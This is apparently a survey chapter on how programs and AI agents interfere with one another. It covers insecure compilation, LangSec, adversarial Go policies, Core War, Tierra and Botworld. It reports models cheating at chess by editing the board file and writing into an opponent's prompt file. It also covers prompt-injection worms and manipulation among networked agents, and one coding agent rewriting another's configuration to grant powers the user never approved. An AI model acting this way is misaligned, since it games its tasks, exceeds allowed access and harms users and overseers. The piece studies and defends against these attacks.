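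Few programmers write down an intended machine, but all of them write source code, so *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) uses the source code as the design. A compiler translates this code into a lower-level target language, where attackers can do things that the source language cannot express.

Write *V* for a vulnerable program and *V*↓ for its compiled form. The attacker supplies a *context* *A*, meaning the code or input that interacts with the compiled program. *B* gives the behaviour of a program together with its context, and the arrow ↦ links a behaviour in the source language to the behaviours in the target language that count as the same. *A* is an exploit of *V* when

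$$\neg\exists\, C:\; B(C[V]) \mapsto B(A[V{\downarrow}])$$

In words, no context *C* in the source language could have produced the same behaviour.

In one example, a program asks for a user's number and looks that user up in a database. The source language requires the input to be an integer, so the program can output only one user's information. The compiled version accepts any text and pastes it into a query in SQL, a language for databases. If an attacker enters a number followed by a condition that is always true, the database returns the entire table of users. No integer could have had this effect, so the attacker's text is an exploit. This kind of attack is called *SQL injection*.

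The definition applies to the tournament if the rules of the game are treated as the source language, so that the only possible contexts are strategies that play C or D. Over 200 rounds against Grudger, the best such strategy cooperates 199 times, defects in the last round and scores 602. Any higher total, such as the 1,000 that Mind Controller can reach, shows that the player used an exploit, even to someone who cannot see how.

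Paykin and colleagues look at behaviour, whereas Dullien looks at states, so their definitions can give different results. Suppose program A defects, and a fault then switches Grudger from defecting back to cooperating. Grudger is now in the same sane state as if A had always cooperated. This state is not weird by Dullien's definition, although his proof for the flat array does deal with jumps of this kind. Paykin and colleagues point out that the definition misses cases where the processor moves between two sane states but the design has no such transition. The reset is an exploit by their definition, because no legal opponent can make Grudger cooperate again after a defection.

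Some behaviour is also wrong only by Dullien's account. A C program might read two neighbouring 32-bit numbers as one 64-bit number. The C standard doesn't define what happens then, so the program has left its intended states. But with a particular compiler, the result may be exactly what a correct C program would have given, and Paykin and colleagues don't count this as an exploit. They admit that some readers may disagree.

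The definition also misses some thefts of information. In one of the paper's examples, an attack makes a program print the password written into its code. The definition doesn't count this as an exploit, because a source-language context that happened to contain the same password could have printed it too. The attack would count if the program loaded a different password each time it ran. Similarly, when Geller reads its opponent's next move, this is not an exploit against Grudger, because an honest player could make the same moves without looking. It becomes an exploit against an opponent that tosses a coin every round, because no honest player could match every move.

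The definition helps in judging repairs. Paykin and colleagues consider a source language without negative numbers and a compiled program that allows them. If the program prints its input, an attacker can make it print −1. Adding a check that prints nothing for negative numbers still leaves an exploit, because the source program always prints something. If the check prints 0 instead, no exploit remains, because every input then leads to behaviour that some legal input could also have caused. A tournament could use the same idea by treating every message other than a single letter C as a defection.

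### Simple input languages

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, turns this kind of repair into a general design rule. Manheim blamed break-ins through defined channels on engineers who neglect it. According to LangSec's *The Tower of Babel*, the internet is insecure because programmers handle input ad hoc, with checks scattered throughout the program. A function may then act on one part of a message before another function has checked the rest. LangSec instead treats the set of valid inputs as a formal language. The program processes a message only after a *recogniser* has checked all of it and confirmed that it belongs to this language.

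How difficult it is to recognise valid input depends on the input language. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, use the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. A machine with a handful of states can recognise the tournament's language, which has only two members, C and D. A format in which one field gives the length of another, as in most network protocols, needs a considerably stronger machine. For languages at the top of the hierarchy, an invalid message may keep the recogniser running forever. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to use a recogniser just strong enough for the input language, and a LangSec slogan describes unneeded computing power in input handling as a "hand-out to attackers".

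Simple languages also help when several programs read the same message. Suppose the tournament program checks A's move and passes it to B, which checks it again with different code. If the two checks handle some unusual message differently, A may be able to send one that passes the tournament program's check as harmless but has a different effect on B. Sassaman and colleagues explain that a general procedure can determine whether two grammars accept the same messages only if the languages are simple enough. They see SQL injection as a related failure, because the attacker's query is valid for the database by itself but not for its role in the larger application.

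Recent failures of the opposite approach, accepting a rich language and blocking its dangerous parts, support LangSec's advice. n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, lets users enter short pieces of code and rewrites the risky parts before running them. In *Weird Machine Compositors*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) found that the rewriting step handled 25 kinds of code element, while the specification they compared it with defines 72. n8n released nine security fixes in January 2026, and in February Cohen and Fogel bypassed all nine with one expression. They work for a security company, which benefits from such findings, but other teams found their own ways past n8n's defences in the same period. Cohen and Fogel recommend allowing a minimal set of elements and rejecting everything else.

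Another flaw came from combining two processing stages, so checking each one separately would not have revealed it. The first stage correctly left a visitor's input as plain text. The next stage scanned the resulting page for code and ran whatever it found, including code the visitor had typed.

Dullien's server shows one limit of LangSec. All nine messages in the attack would pass a perfect recogniser, since each is a valid pair. A recogniser can stop malformed input from causing a weird state, but it can't prevent one that has another cause, such as a hardware fault. Valid messages can also cause trouble through their order. In *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) studied TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. By combining legitimate steps of the protocol, they got past a server's check on the strength of the encryption without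 corrupting any memory. They had built the server to be vulnerable, so the result demonstrates a principle rather than a hole in ordinary web servers. To prevent such an attack, a recogniser would have to treat the entire conversation as one input and reject sequences that the design does not intend.

### Losing at Go to a bad player

All of this assumes that somebody knows what the program is supposed to do with each input. Nobody knows this in any detail for a learned agent, because its behaviour comes from a neural network, a large collection of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs score well. The software that runs the network has a design, and attackers can exploit it like other software. But the network can also respond badly to an input while this software does every multiplication correctly and the processor stays in sane states. There is no intended machine for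 the agent's choices, only a goal such as winning at Go.

The best-known example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an *adversarial policy*, a strategy meant to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general, against KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. It won mainly by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not recognise that the ring was in danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

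In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo. They trained it on positions from the attack, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and used a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

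The adversary passes the postal check, because it wins with legal moves that it could have sent on cards. On this view KataGo has a weakness rather than a malfunction, just as Grudger does against an opponent that defects in the last round. KataGo's developers never intended it to lose to poor play, but that isn't enough to make the ring positions weird states of the player they meant to build. The developers specified little beyond winning, so if departing from their intent counted as a malfunction, every lost game would be an exploit, including one lost to a stronger player. Training the adversary is a different matter, because it relied on querying KataGo's network directly, which is more access than an ordinary opponent has.

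### Prompt injection and agent worms

Agents based on large language models have a further weakness, because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. In *prompt injection*, someone places an instruction in material that the agent is only supposed to read, such as an email or a message from another agent, and the agent follows it. This closely resembles SQL injection, but the usual remedy is not available. A database can keep a value entered by a user separate from the query around it because SQL's grammar distinguishes values from commands, which English grammar does not do. Whether a sentence is an order, a quotation or a request that the agent should refuse depends on who wrote it and why, and a recogniser would have to determine both to sort messages correctly.

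The LangSec approach would be to give the agents a simpler language. Two agents that may send each other only C or D cannot inject instructions into each other, but they also can't do most of the work people use language models for. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that agents need free-form communication to handle a wide range of tasks, but that it also lets disinformation and attacks spread through a network. The danger grows with what the agents can do, so a model that can spend its owner's money can do more harm than one that only writes text. *Agents of Chaos* locates the new failures where language is combined with tools, memory and delegated authority.

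Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test of these dangers on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human user and ran on one of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class variants. The agents became active every few minutes, posted in a forum, sent one another private messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. By the time of the test, many had weeks of conversation history.

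In one experiment, the attacker sent one agent a single message describing a relay game in which each player had to send back private data from its user's wallet and pass the instructions on to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls at the users' expense, until the agents reached their action limits. Computer worms usually spread through software flaws, but this one spread because the agents followed instructions from their peers.

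It is debatable whether this is direct interference. The attack looks like persuasion because the relay message worked through its meaning while the agents' software ran normally, and it would have worked just as well by post. But if the designers intended messages from other agents to serve only as information, the agents departed from their design when they obeyed, and the relay message was an exploit. Paykin and colleagues' definition would settle the question, but it needs a source program specifying how an agent should treat its peers, and nobody has written one. Dullien's idea of a security property is easier to apply, because a designer can state that wallet data must never reach an outsider, and check whether it did, without specifying everything else the agent should do.

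Other attacks in the test were closer to ordinary deceit. The attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another and a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. In a different experiment, three accounts under the attacker's control posed as independent auditors and vouched for one another, and many of the agents they contacted complied with their requests. One victim ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the agent, so the text could keep affecting its behaviour after the conversation ended.

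A filter for known malicious messages would have had trouble catching the attack in another of the experiments. The attacker told one agent, Charlie, to act as an "onboarding buddy" for another, Bob, and to report what it learned. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than forwarding this message. Over five messages, Bob revealed its user's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact, and Charlie passed them all on to the attacker. Nothing in Charlie's questions revealed that the attacker was behind them. The exchange would also satisfy a policy like Rushby's, which specifies who may influence whom, because the attacker was allowed to write to Charlie and Charlie was allowed to write to Bob.

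Microsoft Research recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted, recording which agent told what to whom, and limiting how often and how far messages can travel. The limits have the best support from the test, since a cap on actions ended the worm, although only after all six agents had disclosed their data. A few agents also became more cautious without being specifically instructed to. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research calls these early signs and gives no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The manifesto also spread the same way as the false accusation, through a popular post that other agents believed.

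## Programs that overwrite each other in shared memory

In some artificial worlds, built as games or as models of evolution, every program sits in one shared memory and can overwrite any other. A program there doesn't need a channel that the victim's designers provided, as a malformed message or a prompt injection does. These worlds are the simplest places to watch direct interference, because their programs have hardly any other way to affect one another.

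### A program with one instruction

The computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced the game Core War in 1984. Players write short programs, known as *warriors*, in a simple language called Redcode. A simulator places two warriors at random in a ring of 8,000 memory addresses and runs one instruction from each in turn. An address can hold an instruction or a number, and either warrior may read or change any address. A warrior loses when the simulator can no longer find an instruction to run for it.

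The shortest warrior, the Imp, is the single instruction MOV 0 1. MOV copies the contents of one address to another, and Redcode counts addresses from the current instruction, so 0 means "here" and 1 means "the next address". The Imp therefore copies itself one address ahead. The simulator then moves to that address and runs the copy, and the process repeats around the ring.

Suppose an Imp starts at address 100 and its opponent occupies addresses 103 to 105. The opponent's first two instructions operate on other parts of memory, and the third jumps back to 103.

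| Round | The Imp's turn | The opponent's turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | copies itself from 100 to 101 | runs its own instruction at 103 |
| 2 | copies itself from 101 to 102 | runs its own instruction at 104 |
| 3 | copies itself from 102 to 103, erasing the opponent's first instruction | runs its jump at 105 and goes back to 103 |
| 4 | copies itself from 103 to 104 | finds MOV 0 1 at 103 and copies it to 104 |
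| 5 | copies itself from 104 to 105 | runs MOV 0 1 at 104 and copies it to 105 |

From round 4 on, the opponent runs none of its author's instructions. Dewdney's *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* describes such a program as a new Imp that "flies the same flag", because the simulator still counts it as the opponent. Neither program stops, so the battle is a draw.

A tournament organiser could not decide in advance which addresses belong to the opponent, as one could for program B, because the first successful attack would make the answer wrong. After round 4, only the opponent's place in the simulator's queue remains. The simulator keeps that queue outside the ring, so a warrior that writes to memory can change what the opponent does with its turns but cannot take them away.

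### Bombs and vampires

Many warriors attack from a distance. Dwarf, an early *bomber*, occupies four addresses, one for a counter and three for instructions. It adds 5 to the counter, writes a zero (the bomb) at the address the counter points to, and repeats. The simulator cannot execute a zero, so an opponent that tries to execute one stops. Dwarf drops 1,600 bombs on each trip around the ring, which takes 4,800 turns. Because 8,000 is a multiple of 5, the bombs land on the same addresses every trip, and Dwarf's own code sits between two of them. Any program longer than Dwarf that stays in one place will eventually be hit, even though Dwarf has no information about its opponent's location. When two Dwarfs fight, each wins 30 percent of the time and the rest are draws.

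A *vampire* writes jump instructions into memory instead of zeros. Each jump leads to a "pit", a piece of the attacker's code. If the opponent executes one of these jumps, it spends its next turns running the code in the pit.

A good choice for the pit is Redcode's SPL instruction, which splits a program's execution into two streams. A program's streams share its turns, and Dewdney notes that 1,000 Imps move 1,000 times more slowly than one. A pit that keeps splitting therefore fills the opponent's queue with useless streams. If 999 streams are in the pit and one is still running the opponent's own code, that code gets only one in a thousand of the opponent's turns, and the vampire has plenty of time to find and destroy it.

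Defence is difficult because the defending code is in the same memory as everything else. A two-instruction guard can stop an Imp by repeatedly writing a zero at the address just before itself, if the zero lands before the Imp's next turn. Another early program, Scanner, keeps two copies of itself, compares them and repairs the one it is not running. The repair works only if the running copy is correct, and an attacker may have changed that copy.

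MICE won the first international Core War tournament, which had 31 entries, largely by reproducing. It has eight instructions and keeps placing new copies of itself about 833 addresses further on. Each copy checks whether the value at its first address is still zero. If an Imp has overwritten it, the copy moves on to an instruction that the simulator can't execute, which stops the copy. Losing the copy is probably worthwhile, because a captured copy would keep using turns that would otherwise go to the others.

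### Warriors written by a language model

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model. They gave it a description of Core War and a Redcode manual, and asked it to write warriors and then improve them. They scored each version in simulated battles. At each step, the warriors still running shared a fixed reward, so a warrior could score more by lasting longer or by stopping the others. They grouped the warriors by how many streams each one started and how much memory it used, and kept the best in each group, because a weak design can be a step towards a strong one.

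The first test used 294 warriors written by people. A warrior the model wrote in a single attempt, with no search, beat 1.7 percent of them on average. With eight attempts, the model produced warriors that together beat 22.1 percent. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each human warrior. Together, the resulting warriors beat 89.1 percent of the human ones and at least tied with 96.3 percent. The search made many more attempts than the model did alone, which accounts for some of the difference. It also produced specialists, since the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 percent of the human ones.

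In the second test, each new warrior also had to fight the earlier winners from its own run. Over 96 runs, later warriors did better on average against 317 human-written warriors, and the best warrior that Kumar and colleagues present beat 80 percent of those. Warriors from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code. This trend was weak and visible only across many runs.

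An exploit usually depends on a flaw in a particular program, and the adversary that beat KataGo was built for one opponent. Core War warriors don't need a flaw because nothing protects the opponent's code, so the same bombs and copies can work against programs with very different designs. The experiment does not show that language models tend to interfere, because Core War rewards little besides interference and the prompt explained the game.

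Kumar and colleagues mention only in an appendix that they had to modify the simulator because some of the model's warriors exploited edge cases in it, for instance by making numbers grow exponentially until they were extremely large. No Redcode instruction refers to the simulator, and the warriors could not run code outside the game. But they could still burden the simulator, because it has to store and process every number they create.

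### Parasites in Tierra

Core War players intend their programs to attack. The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to see what would happen without that intention. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with a memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself.

Each copy had its own simulated processor and took turns with the others. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the "reaper" began removing programs, mainly old ones and ones that made errors. Tierra flipped a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, and another for every 10,000 they executed. Most changes were harmful, but a few made programs reproduce faster.

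Ray had noticed that programs in worlds like Core War destroy one another on contact, so he gave each of his programs a version of a cell membrane. Only the program itself could write to its block of memory. It could also reserve a second block and write its offspring there, but it lost write access to that block when the offspring became independent. Ray did not restrict reading or execution, so any program could examine another's code or run it.

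The Tierran language made this easy to do by accident. A jump in Tierra specified a pattern instead of a numbered address, and the system searched outwards in both directions for the nearest match. The search generally covered 200 to 400 instructions, so it often reached into other programs.

The first parasites arose from a single flipped bit. In the original program, one pattern marks the start of the copying routine, and another marks the end of the whole program. The flip turned the first pattern into the second. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those, which left its offspring without a copying routine. When the offspring searched for one, it found a neighbour's. The offspring's processor ran that routine, which copied the offspring.

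Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They interfered by reading and running another program's code, which Tierra's write protection was not meant to stop. They did not change that code, and Ray reports that they did no direct harm except by competing for space and time.

Later, programs of 79 instructions appeared that resisted the parasites. A 45-instruction parasite could coexist indefinitely with the original program, but it soon died out when Ray put it between two of the resistant ones. The resistant programs dominated some runs for long periods, until a parasite of 51 instructions got past their defence. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could do this. He does not explain how the successful one did it.

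Other programs, which Ray called *hyper-parasites*, exploited the parasites. One had 80 instructions and differed from the original in 19 of them. When a parasite's processor entered the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine sent it to the hyper-parasite's reproduction code instead of returning control. That code loaded the processor's registers with the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that this kind of theft was like a neighbour rewiring your electricity to another house while you went on paying for it.

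A hyper-parasite has the same effect as a vampire in Core War, but it never writes to its victim's memory. The parasite's processor enters the hyper-parasite's code on its own because the parasite needs the copying routine there. Write protection doesn't help a program that runs code it doesn't control, since that code can change the values the processor is holding.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions then took over. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because they relied on one another to pass execution along. Cheaters of 27 instructions settled between these programs and captured the processors passing from one to the next.

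Interference did not always reduce variety. In one experiment, Ray turned mutation off and started with programs of 20 different lengths. Only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. Ray compared only two runs, but the result fits the common finding in ecology that a parasite can keep one competitor from taking over.

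Ray didn't design these strategies, but the system he built allowed them. He writes that the operating system and the instruction set determine how programs can interact. If searches had stopped at the edge of a program's own block, the 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced. Tierra therefore shows that selection can quickly find and exploit interactions that a system's design allows. Selection can also find interactions that the designer didn't know were possible, as happened with some evolved electronic circuits.

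### Overwriting among random programs

Ray began with a program that could already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Their language, BFF, has only ten instructions, so most byte values do nothing. In each round, or *epoch*, the simulator paired programs at random and joined each pair into a 128-byte strip. It ran each strip for a limited number of steps, then cut it in half and returned both halves to the population. BFF can copy bytes from one part of the strip to another, so either program could rewrite its partner or itself.

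Programs received no score for any kind of behaviour. The number of programs stayed the same, so a program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner with a copy of itself, which destroyed the partner.

Self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether these programs had been present by chance from the start. In runs of only 128 epochs, a takeover happened 3 times in 1,000. When they added one working replicator by hand, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 percent of runs. Together these figures suggest that fewer than 2 percent of runs began with a replicator. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators came mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other.

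A follow-up by an overlapping team contradicts part of this conclusion. The first experiment could detect replicators only once they had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises a single replicator, by running a program with several random partners in turn and checking whether its copies still work. They could then compare ways of finding the first one:

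| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Running BFF with paired programs | 5 million |
| Drawing programs with every byte equally likely | 29 million |
| Drawing programs in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. The two fastest methods use knowledge about the language that BFF's random starting programs don't contain, so the comparison somewhat favours them. It still shows that a replicator can appear without programs interacting, but a replicator needs interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the more complex kinds of copying between programs, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

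How a self-copying program spreads matters more for direct interference than how it first arises. Once a program can overwrite others with itself, it becomes common without any goal or plan, and without anyone rewarding it. The programming language still has to make such a program reasonably likely to arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes. No replicators arose from random SUBLEQ programs in billions of executions, although one added by hand often took over. In simulations of the Z80, a real processor, replicators did arise among 16-byte programs. Early replicators usually copied themselves using the processor's stack. Later ones, which used the Z80's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory, replaced them.

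### Robots that can read and destroy one another

Most of the programs in these worlds have no model of their opponents. An Imp overwrites empty addresses and enemy code alike. A few Core War programs respond to signs of attack. Raidar, for example, surrounds itself with addresses full of ones and moves if any of them changes. But Raidar does not predict what its attacker will do, and GPT-4.1 mini takes no part in a battle once it has written a warrior. So these worlds can't show when an agent would choose to interfere, or how it would act if it knew that others could read its plans.

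Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed Botworld 1.0 in 2014 as a concrete world for studying agents that can modify themselves and are part of their environment. When MIRI announced Botworld, it argued that the usual separation of agent and environment, as in AIXI, may be a poor fit for such agents.

Botworld is a grid of squares that contain robots and items. Each robot carries a small computer whose registers hold its program and data. A robot can pick up items, build another robot from parts in its square and give the new robot a program. It can also destroy another robot, or inspect it to see what is in its registers. The code treats both as attacks, and a robot can carry shields against them. *Exploring Botworld* shows that a register may contain instructions, ordinary data or a command such as "Inspect 1", so a robot that reads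 another's registers may learn what the other is about to do.

Botworld's rules define inspection and destruction as specific moves, whereas a Core War program can interfere with another using the same MOV instruction it uses for other purposes. This makes Botworld easier to analyse but less likely to produce an attack that its designers did not expect. Unlike AIXI, Botworld can still represent an agent's decision rule as part of the world, where another robot can read or destroy it.

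The robots' language seriously limits Botworld in practice because it has only four basic instructions. Soares and Fallenstein suggest replacing it with something easier when modelling particular decision problems. Many robots would need to reason about the laws of Botworld, which are hard even to write in this language. Botworld is therefore better for stating problems about embedded agents precisely than for watching agents solve them. Language models can do much more of this kind of reasoning than the robots can, and AI agents that edit shared files also have memory that others can overwrite.

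## Changing an AI agent's stored goals, instructions, inputs or outputs

An attacker who can write to a victim's memory could destroy or replace the victim's program, but it may be more useful to leave the program working well and change its goal, its information or what happens to its decision. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this *goal co-option*, whether the opponent controls the system the victim runs on or another system it relies on. Manheim remarks that an insecure computer is a tempting target because attacking it may take much less effort than fooling the agent running on it.

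He describes three models of goal co-option, each in one sentence and without numbers. The opponent can modify the victim's reward function (the rule that scores outcomes), intercept and change the victim's output, or alter the data and labels the victim relies on. A small choice problem shows how the models differ.

### Three attacks on one decision

Suppose V is a purchasing agent that picks a supplier for its owner, and an opponent, O, profits if V picks supplier Z.

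| Supplier | Value to V's owner | Value to O |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 9 |

V knows the values to its owner and picks the highest. If nobody interferes, it picks X. O can change this in three ways:

| What O does | What V concludes | What V can notice after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a 9-point bonus for Z to V's reward function | Z is best, with 11 points | Nothing, because the purchase scores 11 as expected |
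| Replaces "X" with "Z" in V's order | X is best, with 10 points | Z arrived although V ordered X |
| Swaps the stored ratings of X and Z | Z is best, with 10 points | The purchase is worth 2 instead of 10 |

Each time, the owner gets 2 instead of 10 and O gets 9 instead of 0, although V makes no reasoning mistakes. V's skill even works against its owner, who would get 6 on average from an agent that picked suppliers at random.

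This suggests that V might protect its owner by optimising less, for example by acting as a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-rated options. If V chooses at random between the top two, the owner gets 4 on average when O has swapped the ratings, instead of 2, but only 8 when nobody interferes, instead of 10. If O swaps the ratings with probability *p*, the owner gets 10 − 8*p* on average when V picks the best-rated option and 8 − 4*p* when V chooses at random, so the random choice is better only if O attacks more than half the time. Choosing at random does nothing against a changed order. Manheim also doubts this kind of defence, because he thinks limiting optimisation can keep an agent from exploiting others but does not protect it from being exploited.

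The last column of the second table assumes that V gets an accurate report of what arrived. If O can change the report too, V notices nothing in any of the three cases. Even with an accurate report, V can't detect the change to its reward function, because it judges the purchase by the altered rule. Only someone who still has the original rule, such as the owner, can see the difference.

The three attacks also differ in how clearly they count as direct interference. Adding the bonus changes V's own computation. Swapping the ratings changes a record that V then reads in the normal way, and changing the outgoing order affects only what happens after V has decided. If the boundary encloses only V's code and memory, Critch's infiltration measure registers only the bonus. To count the other two, a modeller has to treat the ratings and the outgoing order as parts of V.

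Altering stored data resembles *input spoofing*, another failure on Manheim's list, in which the opponent produces false evidence, such as fake reviews, for the victim to learn from. A spoofer, however, has no access to the records. Manheim points out that changing the inputs may leave fewer traces where false evidence is impossible to produce or easy to detect. He cites work by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert in which changing a limited number of training labels severely reduced the performance of support vector machines, programs that learn to sort data into classes.

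### Whether goal co-option is a separate failure

A reader of Manheim's 2018 essay objected that goal co-option seemed to be a special case of adversarial misalignment, another failure the essay lists. That in turn seemed to the reader to be a special case of the *principal-agent problem*, the problem in economics of getting someone to act in your interest when they have interests of their own. Manheim replied without defending the distinction. He said there was a lot of related work, with so many connections that sorting them out might take another paper, though he wasn't sure how useful that paper would be.

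Manheim's definitions give the objection some support. In adversarial misalignment, the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system, and the opponent picks situations that the victim's model handles badly. Goal co-option fits this description if tampering is an influence that the victim failed to model. Manheim also attributes all five failures he describes to models that don't fully account for other agents.

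The case for a separate category is that a better model of the opponent doesn't always help. If V knows that O has swapped the ratings of X and Z, it can swap them back, so the reader's objection applies well to altered data. But if V foresees the bonus and fails to prevent it, V will still choose Z, because Z scores highest under the new rule. KataGo is better placed against an opponent that surrounds its rings of stones, since it could in principle learn to see the danger.

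### Moving the pieces in a file

Between January 10 and February 13, 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether language models would cheat when asked to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them or any human. Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model and gave the models a scratchpad so that researchers could read their reasoning. *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier, 2025) summarises the results.

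While losing a game against Stockfish, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, giving itself a winning position. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish* describes the file as text in a standard chess notation. The edit left Stockfish's ability to evaluate positions intact but gave it a false position to evaluate. In Manheim's terms, o1-preview altered the victim's data.

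o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent. At least five other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried only after the researchers dropped hints. o1-preview succeeded in 6 percent of trials, or about one in six of its attempts, and R1 never did. Not every attempt was an attack on Stockfish. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reports that some models used Stockfish itself to help them win.

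The agent started the change in these trials, unlike in most demonstrations of tampering. But people chose an opponent the models could not beat and let the models write to the file, so Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing* went too far in taking the trials to imply that AI can develop manipulative strategies without any human input. The wording of the instructions may also have mattered. According to The Decoder, Palisade's researchers thought that calling the opponent "powerful" was enough to make o1-preview manipulate files. One critic said that if he were told to "win" rather than to "play", he would not assume that the point was to play chess as well as he could. A researcher on the project acknowledged some ambiguity but replied that the rules of chess are well known and that most models did not cheat under the same instructions.

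Stockfish could not have detected the edit from the file alone, because the file records the positions of the pieces but not the moves that led to them. A program that kept its own list of moves would have detected the edit immediately.

Later experiments found the same behaviour in newer models. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* reports that the effect was larger with OpenAI's o3 and that models sometimes disabled their opponent entirely. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* adapted Palisade's set-up and added tic-tac-toe, a simpler game that the model also could not win honestly. It reports sophisticated hacking only in closed frontier models, including GPT-5, and states that it is unclear why models do this. Both follow-ups build on Palisade's design, so they don't show how often models would tamper if they could also win by playing well.

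### Writing into an opponent's prompt

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models under less extreme conditions. The models played eight two-player games, including Battleship, a blind auction and haggling over a used car. The player under test also had access to a small file system with two planted files. One contained both players' system prompts. The other had a name suggesting "runtime reminders", and the game added whatever it contained to the opponent's observation on every turn. The instructions told the player to follow the rules of the game but did not mention the files.

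Each model played runs of three games and kept its memory between games. On average, the models read the opponent's prompt in 17.5 percent of runs and wrote to the reminders file in 3.8 percent. The second average depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote to the file in 31.4 percent of its runs. GLM-5.1 did so in 5.7 percent, three other models in 2.9 percent each, and the remaining seven never did. These percentages are consistent with 35 runs per model, which would make 2.9 percent a single run.

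Roth and colleagues counted any text that reached the opponent, even if it didn't change the opponent's play. They argue that much of the hacking in their tests was deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them and often repeated a hack after using it once. They admit that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Curiosity explains reading a file better than it explains writing to one that feeds an opponent's prompt. The researchers described the opponent in different ways, from very weak to cutting-edge, but this made little difference.

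The opponent had little chance of noticing the change because it had no access to the file system and the new text arrived as part of its normal observation. It could only judge whether the text looked suspicious.

This is better evidence than the chess experiment that an agent may tamper with another agent's inputs without anyone suggesting it, because these games were winnable. But the researchers deliberately created the opportunity to tamper, and most of the models ignored it.

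### Settings that another agent can edit

Programmers now often run several coding agents on the same project, for instance to have one review another's work. Each agent keeps its settings and standing instructions in ordinary files, which may be in folders the other agents can write to. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger demonstrated an attack that exploits this arrangement with GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code.

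The attacker first takes control of Copilot through prompt injection, for example by putting instructions in material that Copilot reads. Copilot then edits Claude Code's configuration to add a malicious server to the list of outside tools Claude Code may use. It can also change Claude Code's standing instructions. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code can then edit Copilot's settings in return. Rehberger describes this as one agent "freeing" another, because the edits give the second agent powers that its user never approved.

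The attack gets around an earlier fix. Rehberger had previously shown that injected text could make an agent loosen its own security settings, and some vendors responded by requiring the user's permission for such edits. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, observes that this protection fails once a second agent in the same environment can make the change. The settings file needed protection from edits by any agent.

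Claude Code had no obvious way to detect the change, because it read the altered settings from their usual location. The developer could have noticed by reviewing changes to the configuration files. Rehberger recommends keeping each agent's configuration away from other agents and asking the user before an agent writes to such files. He reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix.

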